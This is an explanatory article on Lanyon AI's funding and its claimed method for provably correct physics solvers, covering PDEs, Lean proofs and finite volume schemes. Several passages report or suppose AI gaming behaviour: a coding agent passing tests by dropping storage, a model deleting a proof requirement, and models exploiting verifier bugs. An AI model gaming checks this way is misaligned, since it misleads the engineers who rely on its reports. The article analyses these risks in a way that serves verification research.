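# Lanyon AI: its $10.6 million funding round and its method for provably correct scientific software

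## The company, its funding and the problem it addresses

Lanyon AI, a company in Princeton, New Jersey, is building an AI agent for scientific programming. Given a physical problem, such as air flowing past a wing, the agent (also named Lanyon) is meant to return a program that simulates it and a mathematical proof that the program matches a formal description of its task. Jonathan Gorard, Ammar Hakim and James Juno founded the company after working at Princeton University, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory or both. The company stayed out of public view until 17 August 2026, when it announced a first funding round of $10.6 million.

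### The round and its investors

The venture capital firm Dimension led the round, and Industrious Ventures also took part, according to the company's PR Newswire press release (Lanyon AI, 2026). The company's first markets are aerospace engineering, space and atmospheric propulsion, and nuclear energy. In the AI industry, it also wants to work on optimizing GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors, and on frontier AI inference, which means running large trained models to get answers from them. This work differs from simulating a rocket nozzle or a reactor, and the company does not explain in the press release how one method would serve both.

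Dimension's background is in biotechnology. According to Semafor's *Venture firm Dimension raises $500M second fund to bridge software-biotech gap* (2024), the firm wanted its second fund for companies that use AI to develop drugs, so a maker of physics code is rather different from the companies it was seeking then. Industrious Ventures is a more obvious match. According to the investor directory Massinvestor, it was founded in 2019 and its fields include aerospace, defence, robotics, manufacturing and agriculture.

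Morgan Lewis (2026), the law firm that advised the company on the deal, gives the same amount and the same two investors, and calls the round "pre-seed", an informal name for the earliest outside money a start-up takes, usually before it has a finished product or paying customers. A "seed" round normally comes next, but the boundary isn't fixed. *Lanyon AI*, from the funding database VCBacked, lists the same $10.6 million as "seed". Under either label, this was probably the company's first round, and investors were probably backing the founders and their research more than a business.

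Neither the company nor its law firm disclosed a valuation, the round's closing date or the names of any individual investors. Reports that the round closed in July and that Siqi Chen was an angel investor (someone who invests their own money) therefore remain unconfirmed. Chen founded the finance-software company Runway and, according to Mercury's *Siqi Chen*, has invested in nearly a hundred companies.

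### The founders

Gorard, the chief executive, is an applied mathematician best known for co-founding the Wolfram Physics Project with Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica. The project, made public in 2020, is an attempt to derive the known laws of physics from simple rules that repeatedly rewrite a network of abstract points. Few physicists have adopted its account of nature, and Lanyon's method does not depend on it. The method does use the project's technique of repeatedly applying exact replacement rules to a symbolic expression until it has the desired form.

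Hakim, the chief technology officer, and Juno come from plasma physics, the study of gases so hot that electrons have come loose from their atoms. Both are long-standing developers of Gkeyll, an open-source code for simulating plasmas in fusion devices and in space. Gkeyll can treat a plasma as a fluid, with a density, velocity and temperature at each point. It can also track how many particles at each point move at each velocity. This is more faithful but takes far more computation, because the program must cover up to six dimensions (three of position, three of velocity) as well as time. Gorard has also worked on Gkeyll. The founders have therefore spent years writing by hand the kind of program they now want a machine to write and prove correct.

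Their record in formal proof is shorter. In the press release, Simon Barnett, Dimension's head of research, credits the team with "decades of formal methods expertise", but according to the same release, the three of them have five decades of combined experience in applied mathematics, computational physics and scientific AI.

### Equations and solvers

Most of the code in question solves partial differential equations. A partial differential equation, or PDE, relates a quantity's rates of change in space and time. One of the simplest is the linear advection equation, which describes something drifting along at a steady speed, such as smoke in a constant wind:

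∂u/∂t + a ∂u/∂x = 0

Here u is the concentration of smoke at position x and time t, and a is the speed of the wind. The equation ties how fast the concentration changes at a fixed spot to how steeply it varies along the wind's path. It has an exact solution: whatever shape the cloud had at the start slides downwind at speed a, unchanged. (The one public repository on the company's GitHub page, where Lanyon AI describes its solvers as "end-to-end formally verified", covers this equation and versions of it in which the smoke also spreads out.)

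For most PDEs that engineers care about, nobody has a formula for the solution. They use a solver instead, a program that computes an approximate one. A common design cuts space into small cells and time into short steps, stores one number per cell, and works out at each step how much of the quantity crosses each boundary between cells. That rate of crossing is the flux. For smoke blowing from left to right, the whole solver comes down to one line, repeated for every cell at every step:

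```
new[i] = u[i] - c * (u[i] - u[i-1])
```

The number c is the fraction of a cell's width that the wind covers in one time step. In each step, a cell loses some smoke to the cell on its right and gains some from the cell on its left. The output only approximates the true solution. When c is less than 1, the cloud moves at the right speed but its edges gradually blur, although nothing in the equation causes blurring.

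### Why simulation code is hard to trust

Programmers normally test a program by running it on inputs for which they know the right output. They can do this for the drifting smoke, but not for turbulence in a fusion reactor that nobody has built, because running the simulation is how people hope to find out the answer. Comparing a simulation with measurements does not prove whether the code is correct. A disagreement may come from the code, the equations, the data about materials or the instrument, and results can agree because two errors cancel.

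Developers get round this by testing on problems with known answers. Some are simplified cases with an exact formula. For others, developers pick a function, calculate the extra term that would make it the equation's solution, and check that the solver recovers it. They also shrink the cells and check whether the error falls as fast as theory predicts. These methods catch a lot of bugs, but the run an engineer needs is almost never one of the test cases.

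The one-line solver above has a flaw of this kind. It always uses the value from the left-hand neighbour, which is right as long as the wind blows from the left. A developer could test it on a hundred clouds of different shapes and get good results each time. If the wind reverses, so that c becomes negative, the numbers swing up and down and grow without limit. That failure is easy to notice. The blurring is harder to notice, because in a simulation where the smoke is supposed to spread out a little, nobody can tell by eye how much of the spreading is physics and how much comes from the solver.

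Using AI to write the code adds another difficulty, because an agent that works towards passing tests may pass them in ways no one intended. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data, and still passed every test. A physics solver has, if anything, fewer reliable tests than a database for catching such a change.

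### Specifications, proofs and proof assistants

The alternative to more tests is formal verification. Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, describes it as a formal specification and a proof that links the software's behaviour to that specification. A specification states precisely, in a formal language, what a program must do. Miyazono adds that few people have the skills to write specifications and proofs, and that AI may soon make up for the shortage.

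A piece of a solver small enough to verify here moves an amount f of smoke from a left-hand cell to a right-hand one:

```
left  = left - f
right = right + f
```

A reasonable specification is that the total amount of smoke stays the same for all values of left, right and f. A test can confirm this for left = 5, right = 3 and f = 1, while the proof covers every case because (left − f) + (right + f) = left + right by algebra.

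A proof assistant is software that checks such proofs step by step. The best known at the moment is Lean, and an older one is Rocq. In Lean, the statement and its proof look like this:

```
theorem total_unchanged (left right f : ℝ) :
    (left - f) + (right + f) = left + right := by
  ring
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, and ℝ stands for the real numbers. With `ring`, Lean finds the proof by routine algebra, and a small core program called the kernel then checks it. If someone mistypes the second plus sign as a minus, Lean rejects the theorem. Real projects prove much harder theorems in the same way. Lorica's example is lean-zip, an implementation of a common compression format, whose developers proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original.

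Even the small example has two remaining gaps. The first is that its specification is weak, because a program that moves no smoke at all also keeps the total unchanged and so passes. Valim (2026), in *Formally verifying Erlang/Elixir programs with embedded Lean proofs*, illustrates this problem with sorting. Many programming languages can automatically check that a function takes a list of integers and returns a list of integers, but a function that always returns the empty list passes that check. Valim adds further properties, including that each element of the output is no larger than the next, and that every element of the input appears in the output the same number of times. Always returning the empty list still satisfies the first of these, and returning the input unchanged satisfies the second, so it takes both to specify sorting. The full list of properties is much less obvious for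 a solver.

The other gap is between the Lean theorem, which concerns a formula about real numbers, and the program, which is two lines of code running on a machine that rounds its arithmetic. Lean cannot check that the theorem describes the program. A formal statement that differs from the code or idea it is supposed to express is a misformalization, and its proof can still be flawless. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn mathematicians that a Lean certificate shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A person still has to read the statement and judge whether it means what its author thinks it means.

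Checking proofs by computer is still useful. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and that three papers without any Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Proof assistants catch this kind of mistake. The same post mentions a bug found in Lean itself and recommends further tests before relying on Lean code written by AI.

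### What the company claims

Lanyon AI aims to solve these problems by changing what the language model writes. Many companies have an AI model write code and then translate that code, or the mathematics behind it, into a proof assistant's language, a process called autoformalization. In the press release, Gorard objects that the code and the proof may then not match. *Our Vision* (Gorard, 2026) sets the longer-term goal of a single formal language for mathematics, computation and physics, and describes the research plan as "to build a type system for the physical universe". A type system is the kind of automatic check that Valim found too weak for sorting. The company aims to build one strong enough to reject bad physics code, and to use it during training as well, so that a model learns from having its work accepted or rejected.

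The specific claims in Lanyon AI's press release are these:

- Any code or data that the agent generates is provably correct by construction, meaning that the procedure can only output code that meets its formal specification.
- The language model writes only the specification. Symbolic methods then expand it into code and proofs at the same time, and if the proof fails, no code comes out and the agent tries again.
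- This arrangement avoids the risk of misformalization that autoformalization carries.
- Within seconds, the agent can simulate complex physical systems, prove sophisticated theorems and invent new state-of-the-art algorithms.
- It needs a tiny fraction of the tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and computing cost of general models such as GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, because its specification language is condensed and specific to the domain.
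- No other AI agent currently available offers the same guarantee of correctness.

The press release gives no benchmark, cost figure or worked example to support any of these claims, and some are much stronger than others. A well-designed generator could produce code that matches its specification, provided that the generator's own rules are sound. The claim that the resulting data are correct is stronger and also ambiguous, because a simulation can follow its specification exactly and still approximate the equation poorly, and the equation can itself be a poor description of the reactor.

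Barnett goes further than Gorard, saying that Lanyon's languages ensure that the generated code, the formal specification and the engineer's intent all agree. No proof can establish that code matches the engineer's intent unless someone has first written that intent down correctly. For example, a program that does nothing meets the formal specification "No smoke appears or vanishes."

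## How the Lanyon agent is said to turn a request into code and a proof

According to Lanyon AI (2026), the agent's language model writes the specification, symbolic methods generate the code and proofs, and the process starts over if a proof fails. The symbolic methods are ordinary programs that apply fixed mathematical rules. Gorard calls this design "neurosymbolic", with ideas coming from the neural network and reliability from the symbolic part.

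The specification is in a domain-specific language, a small language made for one kind of problem. According to *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026), language models write code very fast but need clear boundaries for that code to match what someone intended, and a small language sets those boundaries. A model that writes a gas solver in C can get an array index wrong or read the wrong part of memory. It can't make those mistakes in a language without arrays or memory, though it can still choose the wrong physics or an unsuitable method.

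### One request, step by step

Lanyon's specification language does not appear to be public, so the example below is an illustration in invented notation. Its physics comes from *Shock with Confidence* (Gorard and Hakim, 2025), in which the two founders generate C code and proofs from equations described in the programming language Racket.

Suppose an engineer asks for a simulation of a one-metre tube of gas, closed at both ends, with a membrane across the middle. The gas on the left is ten times as dense as the gas on the right, and the membrane suddenly bursts. A simple model keeps the temperature constant and tracks the density ρ and the momentum ρu, where u is the velocity of the gas:

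∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρu)/∂x = 0

∂(ρu)/∂t + ∂(ρu² + ρv²)/∂x = 0

The first equation means that mass can move but is never created or destroyed. The second means the same for momentum, with ρv² as the pressure. The constant v is the speed of sound in this gas, which depends on the temperature and is 300 metres per second here.

The language model receives the engineer's sentence and returns a specification, perhaps this one:

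```
equations   gas at constant temperature, sound speed 300
tube        0 to 1, 400 cells, closed ends
start       density 10 left of 0.5, density 1 right of it, at rest
method      Lax-Friedrichs
time step   0.000008
prove       total mass stays the same
            no wave crosses more than one cell per step
```

Lax-Friedrichs is one of the simplest methods for computing the flux between two cells. Any error at this step comes from the language model. It might put the dense gas on the wrong side, or choose the constant-temperature equations when the engineer wants to know how hot the tube gets. (A real gas heats up when a shock, a sudden jump in density and pressure, passes through it.) The later steps start from the specification, so they cannot detect either mistake.

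Next, the code generator takes the specification and writes a program. For the mass that crosses from cell i to cell i+1, the Lax-Friedrichs recipe gives this line of C:

```
F[i] = 0.5*(mom[i] + mom[i+1]) - 0.5*(dx/dt)*(rho[i+1] - rho[i]);
```

Here `mom` is the momentum, `dx` the width of a cell and `dt` the time step. The first half of the line averages the flow in the two cells, and the second half smooths out ripples. If a bug in the generator turned the minus sign between the halves into a plus, a ripple in density that alternates from cell to cell would triple in size at every step, and the simulation would soon be worthless. Both properties on the "prove" lines could still hold. Whatever leaves one cell enters its neighbour, so the total mass stays the same for any F, and the limit on waves depends only on their speed, the cell width and the time step.

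The prover takes the same specification and tries to prove those two properties. The mass property follows from simple algebra. The wave property is a version of the CFL condition, a standard requirement for stability. Information in this solver spreads one cell per step, so the solver cannot track a wave that moves faster. While the gas is at rest, sound covers 2.4 millimetres in one time step, just less than the 2.5-millimetre width of a cell. After the membrane bursts, the gas moves right at about 350 metres per second, and sound waves carried along with it cover about 5.2 millimetres per step, more than two cells. The wave property is therefore false, so the prover finds no proof and the agent returns no code.

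So the language model tries again. A good repair is to replace the fixed time step with a rule:

```
time step   0.9 * cell width / speed of fastest wave
```

If the program recalculates the time step as it runs, the fastest wave covers exactly 0.9 of a cell in each step, however fast the gas moves. The proof is now one line of algebra, and the agent releases the program. A C compiler then translates the program into processor instructions, which the processor runs with rounded arithmetic. The compiler or the rounding could introduce an error.

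The model could also make a bad repair by keeping the fixed time step and deleting the line about waves, and the proof would then succeed. This is the same kind of shortcut as the coding agent's faster database that no longer stored data. The model can take it only if it decides which properties the prover must establish. A language that imposed a fixed list of properties on every solver would prevent this, but the company has not disclosed which arrangement it uses.

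### What a failed proof means

A prover can err by accepting a false statement, which would let bad code out, or by failing to prove a true one. For example, a fixed time step of one microsecond would be safe in this tube, because no wave in it gets close to the 2,500 metres per second needed to cross a cell in that time. But to prove this, the prover has to establish an upper limit on the speed of the gas for the whole run, which is much harder than the one-line algebra above. A prover that can't do this will reject a good solver.

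Under the procedure described, the company's claim that the agent is "100% reliable" can only mean that it never releases code without a proof. The claim doesn't cover how often the agent releases code, so an agent that refused every request would also be 100% reliable in this sense. According to the press release, the agent retries until it succeeds, but for some requests there may be no specification that the prover can handle.

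The founders' work contains a likely example. Gorard and Hakim report full proofs for solvers of three sets of equations, but only partial or conditional proofs for the constant-temperature gas equations used here. If the agent used that prover and rejected all unproved code, it might never have returned the engineer's solver, though the company may well have a stronger prover now.

It is also unclear what the agent proves. Lanyon AI writes that the agent produces no code if it cannot prove the *specification* correct, but its headline claim is that the *code* always matches the specification. The proof seems more likely to be about the chosen method, for instance that it conserves mass, because the agent responds to a failed proof by asking the language model for a new specification. That would be a strange remedy if the proof were about the match between code and specification, since a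 failure would then point to a fault in the generator. The 2025 system also tries to prove properties of the method, including stability and conservation. If this reading is right, the match between code and specification depends mainly on the generator, and less on the proof than the press release suggests.

### Autoformalization and misformalization

Gorard argues for the design by comparing it with autoformalization. With autoformalization, the gas solver would be a C program, and a separate Lean file would contain a theorem about it and a proof. If someone later corrects the time step in the C file but forgets to update the Lean file, Lean will still accept the proof, even though it is about a program that nobody runs. Gorard calls this misformalization.

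Other researchers use the word for an earlier mistake. *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* (Gordon, 2025) applies it to wrong formal versions of requirements stated in ordinary language. The paper cites studies in which experienced experts made such mistakes with fairly simple specifications in linear temporal logic, a notation for the order in which events must happen. A wrong specification can hide a bug or even make it an official requirement.

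Some of these mistakes come to light when the proof fails. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tries to prove it should discover the error. A statement that is true but weaker than intended can still be proved, so a failed proof won't expose the mistake. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that Lean accepted the file could easily be misled.

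Physics problems can also change meaning when language models translate them into Lean. *FormalScience* (2026) gives what it describes as the first systematic account of this drift, and examines what Lean has verified when it occurs.

Lanyon's design removes the mismatch that Gorard describes. When the engineer changes the length of the tube, the agent regenerates both the code and the proof from the same specification, so neither can be out of date. But a language model still translates the engineer's sentence into the specification, and Gordon's kind of misformalization can happen there just as it can in Lean. A condensed specification probably helps, since an engineer can check seven lines more easily than several hundred.

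The shared source also moves some of the trust to the generator. In autoformalization, somebody should check a new translation for each new program. A generator has the advantage of being one program that people can test, inspect and perhaps prove correct once. But a mistake in it can affect every solver it writes, as with the plus sign above.

Another way to keep code and proof consistent is to translate existing code into Lean. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) does this for cryptographic code already in use, written in the programming language Rust. Symbolic tools, not a language model, translate the code, and AI provers then look for the proofs. Gorard's objection has little force here, because the theorem is about a mechanical translation of the real code. Lanyon instead translates a specification into code, and both methods depend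 on a correct translator. The Rust pipeline works on existing software, whereas Lanyon's method can only produce new programs, and only those that its language can express.

### What "mathematically impossible" depends on

Lanyon AI says it is "mathematically impossible" for the generated code not to match its specification. Stated precisely, this would naturally be a theorem about the generator, saying that for every specification S the agent accepts, the program it generates from S meets S. People can prove such theorems, but this one would hold only under its assumptions, and the code that finally runs would match the specification only if several pieces of software also worked properly.

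A sound prover never accepts a false statement. Lean is among the most closely examined provers in the world, yet its developers still found serious flaws in it in 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a July fix for a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of False. False is a statement that is untrue by definition, and anyone who can prove it can prove anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. One of them overflowed a counter in memory. All three needed deliberately constructed input, so an ordinary user would be very unlikely to trigger them. If Lanyon had built its own prover, it would be smaller and perhaps simpler than Lean, but far fewer people would have tried to break it.

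The generator has to be correct as well. Researchers have proved this about other programs that write programs. For example, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports a 7,800-line correctness proof, made with the help of AI, for the compiler CertiRocq. Lanyon AI calls its symbolic methods reliable, but the press release does not mention a proof of the generator.

The compiler that turns the C into machine instructions can also change the result if it reorders additions, because computer arithmetic is rounded. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, since the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Some compilers reorder sums like this when a programmer asks for maximum speed, and a proof about the original order may then no longer apply to the program that runs.

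None of this makes the company's claim empty. If all these parts work, a mismatch really is impossible, and no amount of testing could show as much. But it is a conditional guarantee, and an outsider can't yet check the conditions, because the company has disclosed little about each part:

| Part of the loop | What the company has disclosed | What it has not disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification language | Condensed and specific to the domain | Its rules, and the equations and methods it covers |
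| Code generator | Expands the specification into code and proofs together | Whether anyone has proved it correct |
| Prover | No proof, no code | Which software it is, what it assumes, which properties it must establish |
| Language model | Writes the specification | Which model it is, and whether Lanyon trained it |
| Retries | Continue until a proof succeeds | The success rate and the usual number of attempts |

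Lanyon AI's public GitHub repository does not contain the agent or its language. It would also help to know whether customers receive the proof as a file they can recheck, ideally with a checker that Lanyon did not write, because they would then have to trust Lanyon's prover much less.

### The planned type system for physics

In the company's vision essay, Gorard is more positive about autoformalization than in the press release. He calls agents that do it one of the first striking demonstrations of "the automation of human *genius*". He says language models became coding agents when people connected them to programming languages, and autoformalization agents when people also connected them to formal mathematics. He presents Lanyon's plan to add physics as the next step, in which the "type system for the physical universe" would do the checking.

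The simplest such check is on units. If the language model wrote the pressure in the gas equations as ρv instead of ρv², the program would be adding two quantities with different units, and a type system could reject it before anyone ran it. Some programming languages and libraries can already do this. A stronger type system might also reject a method that loses mass, or a time step so long that waves travel farther than the solver can track. It could not check whether the temperature in a real tube stays constant, because that depends on the physical tube.

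The plan to use these checks in training relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Gorard argues that progress in programming and mathematics depended on compilers, type-checkers and proof assistants as verifiers, and that engineering and the natural sciences will need their own. This is plausible because a verifier can score millions of attempts at little expense, while a physicist would have to read each solver.

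Training against a verifier also rewards a model for finding the verifier's weak points. According to The Lean Language Reference, an OpenAI agent built two different exploits from one of the Lean bugs above after it was discovered. That work was a deliberate search for flaws, but a model in training could find one by chance and be rewarded for using it. Lanyon's model seems more likely to learn to write specifications that are easy to prove but don't match what the engineer asked for. To discourage this, the score would also have to reflect how well the specification answers the request, which a prover cannot measure.

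## What must hold for a simulation to be correct

A prover checks only the properties it is given, so the value of a proof about a solver depends on whether those properties cover the errors solvers make. The engineer in the last example wants to know what happens in a real tube of gas. Four layers lie between that tube and the numbers on the screen: the equation, the numerical scheme (the recipe behind the solver), the rounded arithmetic and the compiled program. Each can introduce an error, and a proof about one doesn't cover the rest.

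### The layers of error

For the pressure at one point in the tube, the errors add up to at most this:

```
|real - computed| <= |real - equation| + |equation - scheme| + |scheme - computed|
```

In this formula, "equation" means the equation's exact solution, "scheme" means the result the numerical method would give with perfect arithmetic, and "computed" means the machine's output.

The term |real − equation| depends on the physical tube, so no proof can bound it and only measurements can test it. Whether the engineer chose the right equation is a question about the specification, discussed later. *Issues in Computational Fluid Dynamics Code Verification and Validation* (Oberkampf and Blottner, 1997) likewise separates errors in the physical model from errors in the numerical approximation.

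A theorem of numerical analysis can bound the error |equation − scheme|. The usual goal is convergence, meaning that this error shrinks to zero as the cells and time steps shrink. Mathematicians normally prove convergence through two properties that are easier to prove. A scheme is consistent if its formulas approach the equation as the cells shrink, and stable if its output stays bounded as the cells shrink. For linear equations, a consistent scheme converges if and only if it is stable.

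The remaining term, |scheme − computed|, needs a bound on the rounding error and a proof that the source code follows the scheme. In *Trusting Computations*, Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012) did both for a short C program that simulates a vibrating string, and also proved convergence. They added comments to the program stating what it should compute, and a tool turned these into theorems. Automatic provers handled many of the theorems, including those about array bounds and overflow, and the team proved the harder ones in Coq, now called Rocq. Their proof assumes the wave equation and stops at the source code, so it doesn't cover the physics or the compiler. The wave equation is also linear, and its solutions never form shocks from smooth data.

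Tests are a poor substitute for such bounds. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the five best entries in a public competition for fast GPU kernels, the kind of code Lanyon AI wants to optimize. The kernels had to split a matrix into a product of two simpler ones, and some participants built theirs with AI coding agents. All five had passed every accuracy test in the competition. On 1,050 further test cases from the competition's generator, the winner failed 155 and each of the other four failed at least 3, while NVIDIA's much slower routine failed none.

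A proved error bound would cover every input that meets its assumptions. The same group is building a Lean library of such bounds, which apply when each operation has a small relative error and no number gets too large or too small for the format. Showing when a real kernel meets those assumptions is still future work.

The compiler is the last place an error can enter. Many processors can calculate a·b + c in one operation that rounds once, while separate multiplication and addition round twice. On a machine that keeps three digits, 1.01 × 1.01 rounds to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. The combined operation keeps the full product, 1.0201, and returns 0.0001. In *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs*, Tekriwal and Sarracino (2025) proved in Rocq that the two versions differ by no more than a stated rounding bound, as long as all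 values are finite. Their proof covers only this expression, and they matched the two programs by hand. A proof for every optimization in a production compiler is a long way off.

These proofs have little existing work to build on. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched Mathlib, the main Lean library of mathematics, and found that 13 of its roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas concern the accuracy, stability or convergence of numerical methods. Their own library now includes results on finite volume schemes, the family that Gorard and Hakim use, but the results about the schemes themselves are mostly for linear equations.

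### The finite volume method

The equations for smoke and gas above are both conservation laws, with the general form

∂U/∂t + ∂F(U)/∂x = 0

U is the list of conserved quantities, and F(U) is the list of their fluxes. For smoke in a steady wind, U is the concentration u and the flux is au. For the constant-temperature gas, U is the pair (ρ, ρu) and the flux is (ρu, ρu² + ρv²).

Adding up this equation over one cell and one time step gives the finite volume update:

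```
new U[i] = U[i] - (dt/dx) * (F[i] - F[i-1])
```

`U[i]` is the average of U over cell i, and `F[i]` is the average flux during the step across the boundary between cell i and cell i+1. A cell therefore changes by the difference between the fluxes at its two sides. Toro (2026) points out in *Philip L. Roe, the British Scientist. The Cranfield Years and Beyond* that this formula is exact if the averages are exact. The solution becomes approximate because a solver stores only one number per cell for each quantity and has to estimate the flux at the boundary. Most of the design of a finite volume scheme concerns how to make that estimate.

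The update conserves the total for a simple reason. With three cells in a row, and F12 as the flux from cell 1 to cell 2, it gives:

```
new U1 = U1 - (dt/dx) * (F12    - F_left)
new U2 = U2 - (dt/dx) * (F23    - F12)
new U3 = U3 - (dt/dx) * (F_right - F23)
```

When you add the three lines, F12 and F23 each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. Only F_right − F_left remains, so the total can change only through the two ends. The same cancellation works for any number of cells. No mass crosses the ends of a closed tube, so the total mass is constant. The total momentum isn't constant, because the end walls push on the gas, and the fluxes at the ends include that push.

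Because the value of F12 drops out, even a solver that picked its fluxes at random would conserve mass. (On a real computer the cancellation is slightly imperfect, since each cell rounds its own result.)

Finite volume methods also suit shocks. At a jump, ∂F/∂x has no value, so the equation in its original form means nothing there. The balance of what enters and leaves a cell still makes sense. Mathematicians call a function that satisfies this balance everywhere, jumps included, a weak solution. If a jump with U_L on its left and U_R on its right moves at speed s, the balance requires

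F(U_R) − F(U_L) = s (U_R − U_L)

### Two ways to estimate the flux

Gorard and Hakim's 2025 system generates solvers with either of two fluxes. The Lax-Friedrichs flux, which the tube example used, is

```
F = 1/2 * (F(U_L) + F(U_R)) - dx/(2*dt) * (U_R - U_L)
```

where U_L and U_R are now the values in the cells on either side of the boundary. The second part damps ripples by moving material from the fuller cell to the emptier one, so it also blurs anything sharp.

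Philip Roe published his alternative in 1981. At each boundary he replaced the true equations with simpler, linear ones, in which a constant matrix A stands in for the way the flux depends on U. The jump between the two cells then splits into separate waves that each move at a fixed speed:

```
F = 1/2 * (F(U_L) + F(U_R)) - 1/2 * sum over waves p of |λp| * αp * rp
```

The speeds λp are the eigenvalues of A. Each eigenvector rp gives the mix of mass and momentum that one wave carries, and αp gives the amount of that wave in the jump, so the terms αp·rp add up to U_R − U_L. Roe's flux smooths each wave in proportion to its speed. Lax-Friedrichs smooths every wave as if it moved at dx/dt, one cell per step, so it blurs slow waves far more than necessary.

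Smoke has only one wave, with speed a, and Roe's flux reduces to a·u_L when the wind blows from the left and a·u_R when it blows from the right. Using this flux fixes the one-line solver from the start of this account, which always used the left-hand neighbour.

The matrix A has to meet three requirements. It must have real eigenvalues with a full set of eigenvectors, it must agree with the true equations when the two cells hold the same values, and it must satisfy the jump condition

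F(U_R) − F(U_L) = A (U_R − U_L)

This last requirement is what people usually mean by flux conservation for a Roe solver. A program can compute the flux from the left cell by adding the left-moving waves, or from the right cell by subtracting the right-moving waves. The two answers agree only if the jump condition holds. If they disagreed and the program used one answer for each cell, material would appear or vanish at the boundary. The averaged formula above avoids this by giving both cells the same F, whatever A is. The jump condition is still useful there because it makes a lone shock travel at the speed s that the balance requires.

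Satisfying it takes some care. Suppose the gas has density 1 and velocity 0 on the left, and density 4 and velocity 1 on the right. Apart from the pressure term, the momentum flux ρu² jumps by 4. A natural guess for A uses the plain average velocity, 1/2, and gives a jump of 3.25. Roe's average weights each velocity by the square root of the density:

```
u_avg = (sqrt(ρL)*uL + sqrt(ρR)*uR) / (sqrt(ρL) + sqrt(ρR))
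```

In this case it is 2/3, and the jump comes out at exactly 4.

### Real wave speeds and short enough time steps

A system of equations is hyperbolic if every disturbance in it splits into waves that travel at real speeds. The test uses the flux Jacobian, the matrix of how much each flux changes when each conserved quantity changes. For the gas it is

```
J = |    0       1  |
    | v² - u²   2u  |
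```

with eigenvalues u − v and u + v, the speeds of sound waves travelling against and with the flow. The system is hyperbolic when J has only real eigenvalues and a full set of independent eigenvectors.

If someone gave the pressure the wrong sign and typed −ρv², the eigenvalues would be u ± iv, which are not real. Denser gas would have lower pressure, so it would draw in more gas. According to the equations, a five-millimetre ripple in the tube would triple in height about every three microseconds. Shorter ripples would grow even faster, so smaller cells would make the simulation worse, even though the program would still conserve mass perfectly.

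Hyperbolicity is a property of the equations, or of the matrix A in Roe's case. The CFL condition, which the agent's first attempt at the tube violated, also involves the grid. It is

```
a * dt / dx <= 1
```

where a is the speed of the fastest wave in either direction. The left-hand side, known as the Courant number, is the number of cells that this wave crosses in one step. No choice of flux can make up for a time step that is too long, since information still spreads only one cell per step. The Lean library of Fountoulakis and colleagues contains proofs that the condition is necessary for convergence, under stated assumptions about the data and about how one measures the error.

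It isn't sufficient for every scheme. With the wind reversed and a Courant number of one half, the one-line smoke solver becomes

```
new[i] = 1.5*u[i] - 0.5*u[i-1]
```

and a ripple that alternates between +1 and −1 doubles at every step. Lax-Friedrichs behaves much better. For smoke, with c as the Courant number (negative if the wind blows from the right), it works out to

```
new[i] = (1+c)/2 * u[i-1] + (1-c)/2 * u[i+1]
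```

If c is between −1 and 1, neither weight is negative and the two add up to 1. Each new value is then a weighted average of two old ones and can't fall outside their range, so the values can't grow without limit.

Proofs on a computer sometimes need a stricter condition than the textbook one. Boldo and colleagues required the Courant number to stay below 1 by some fixed margin, because the constants in their convergence proof could grow without bound as that number approached 1. In the C program, they allowed margins as small as 2⁻⁵⁰, about a millionth of a billionth.

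### Flux limiters and total variation

Lax-Friedrichs and Roe's flux are both first-order accurate: for smooth solutions, halving the cell width roughly halves the error. With a second-order scheme the error falls to about a quarter, which saves a great deal of computing. The best-known simple one is the Lax-Wendroff method. For smoke at a Courant number of one half, it is

```
new[i] = 3/8*u[i-1] + 3/4*u[i] - 1/8*u[i+1]
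```

The negative weight can produce negative values at sharp edges. If the cells hold 0, 0, 1, 1, the second cell becomes −1/8, but an amount of smoke can't be negative. Godunov's theorem shows that no scheme with fixed, non-negative weights is more than first-order accurate for this equation, so a better choice of fixed weights can't solve this.

The way out is to let the weights depend on the data, so that the solver uses a second-order flux where the solution is smooth and a first-order one near a jump. Toro writes the blend as

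```
F = F_low + φ(r) * (F_high - F_low)
```

The function φ is the flux limiter. Its input r compares neighbouring slopes. When the wind blows from the left, r is the change from cell i−1 to cell i, divided by the change from cell i to cell i+1. In a smooth stretch the two changes are nearly equal, so r is close to 1. At a peak or a trough they have opposite signs, so r is negative. Gorard and Hakim apply φ slightly differently but for the same purpose. They use it to estimate the values on each side of a boundary, then compute the flux from those values.

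To judge whether a limiter prevents false ripples, one adds up the sizes of all the jumps between neighbouring cells:

```
TV = sum over i of |u[i+1] - u[i]|
```

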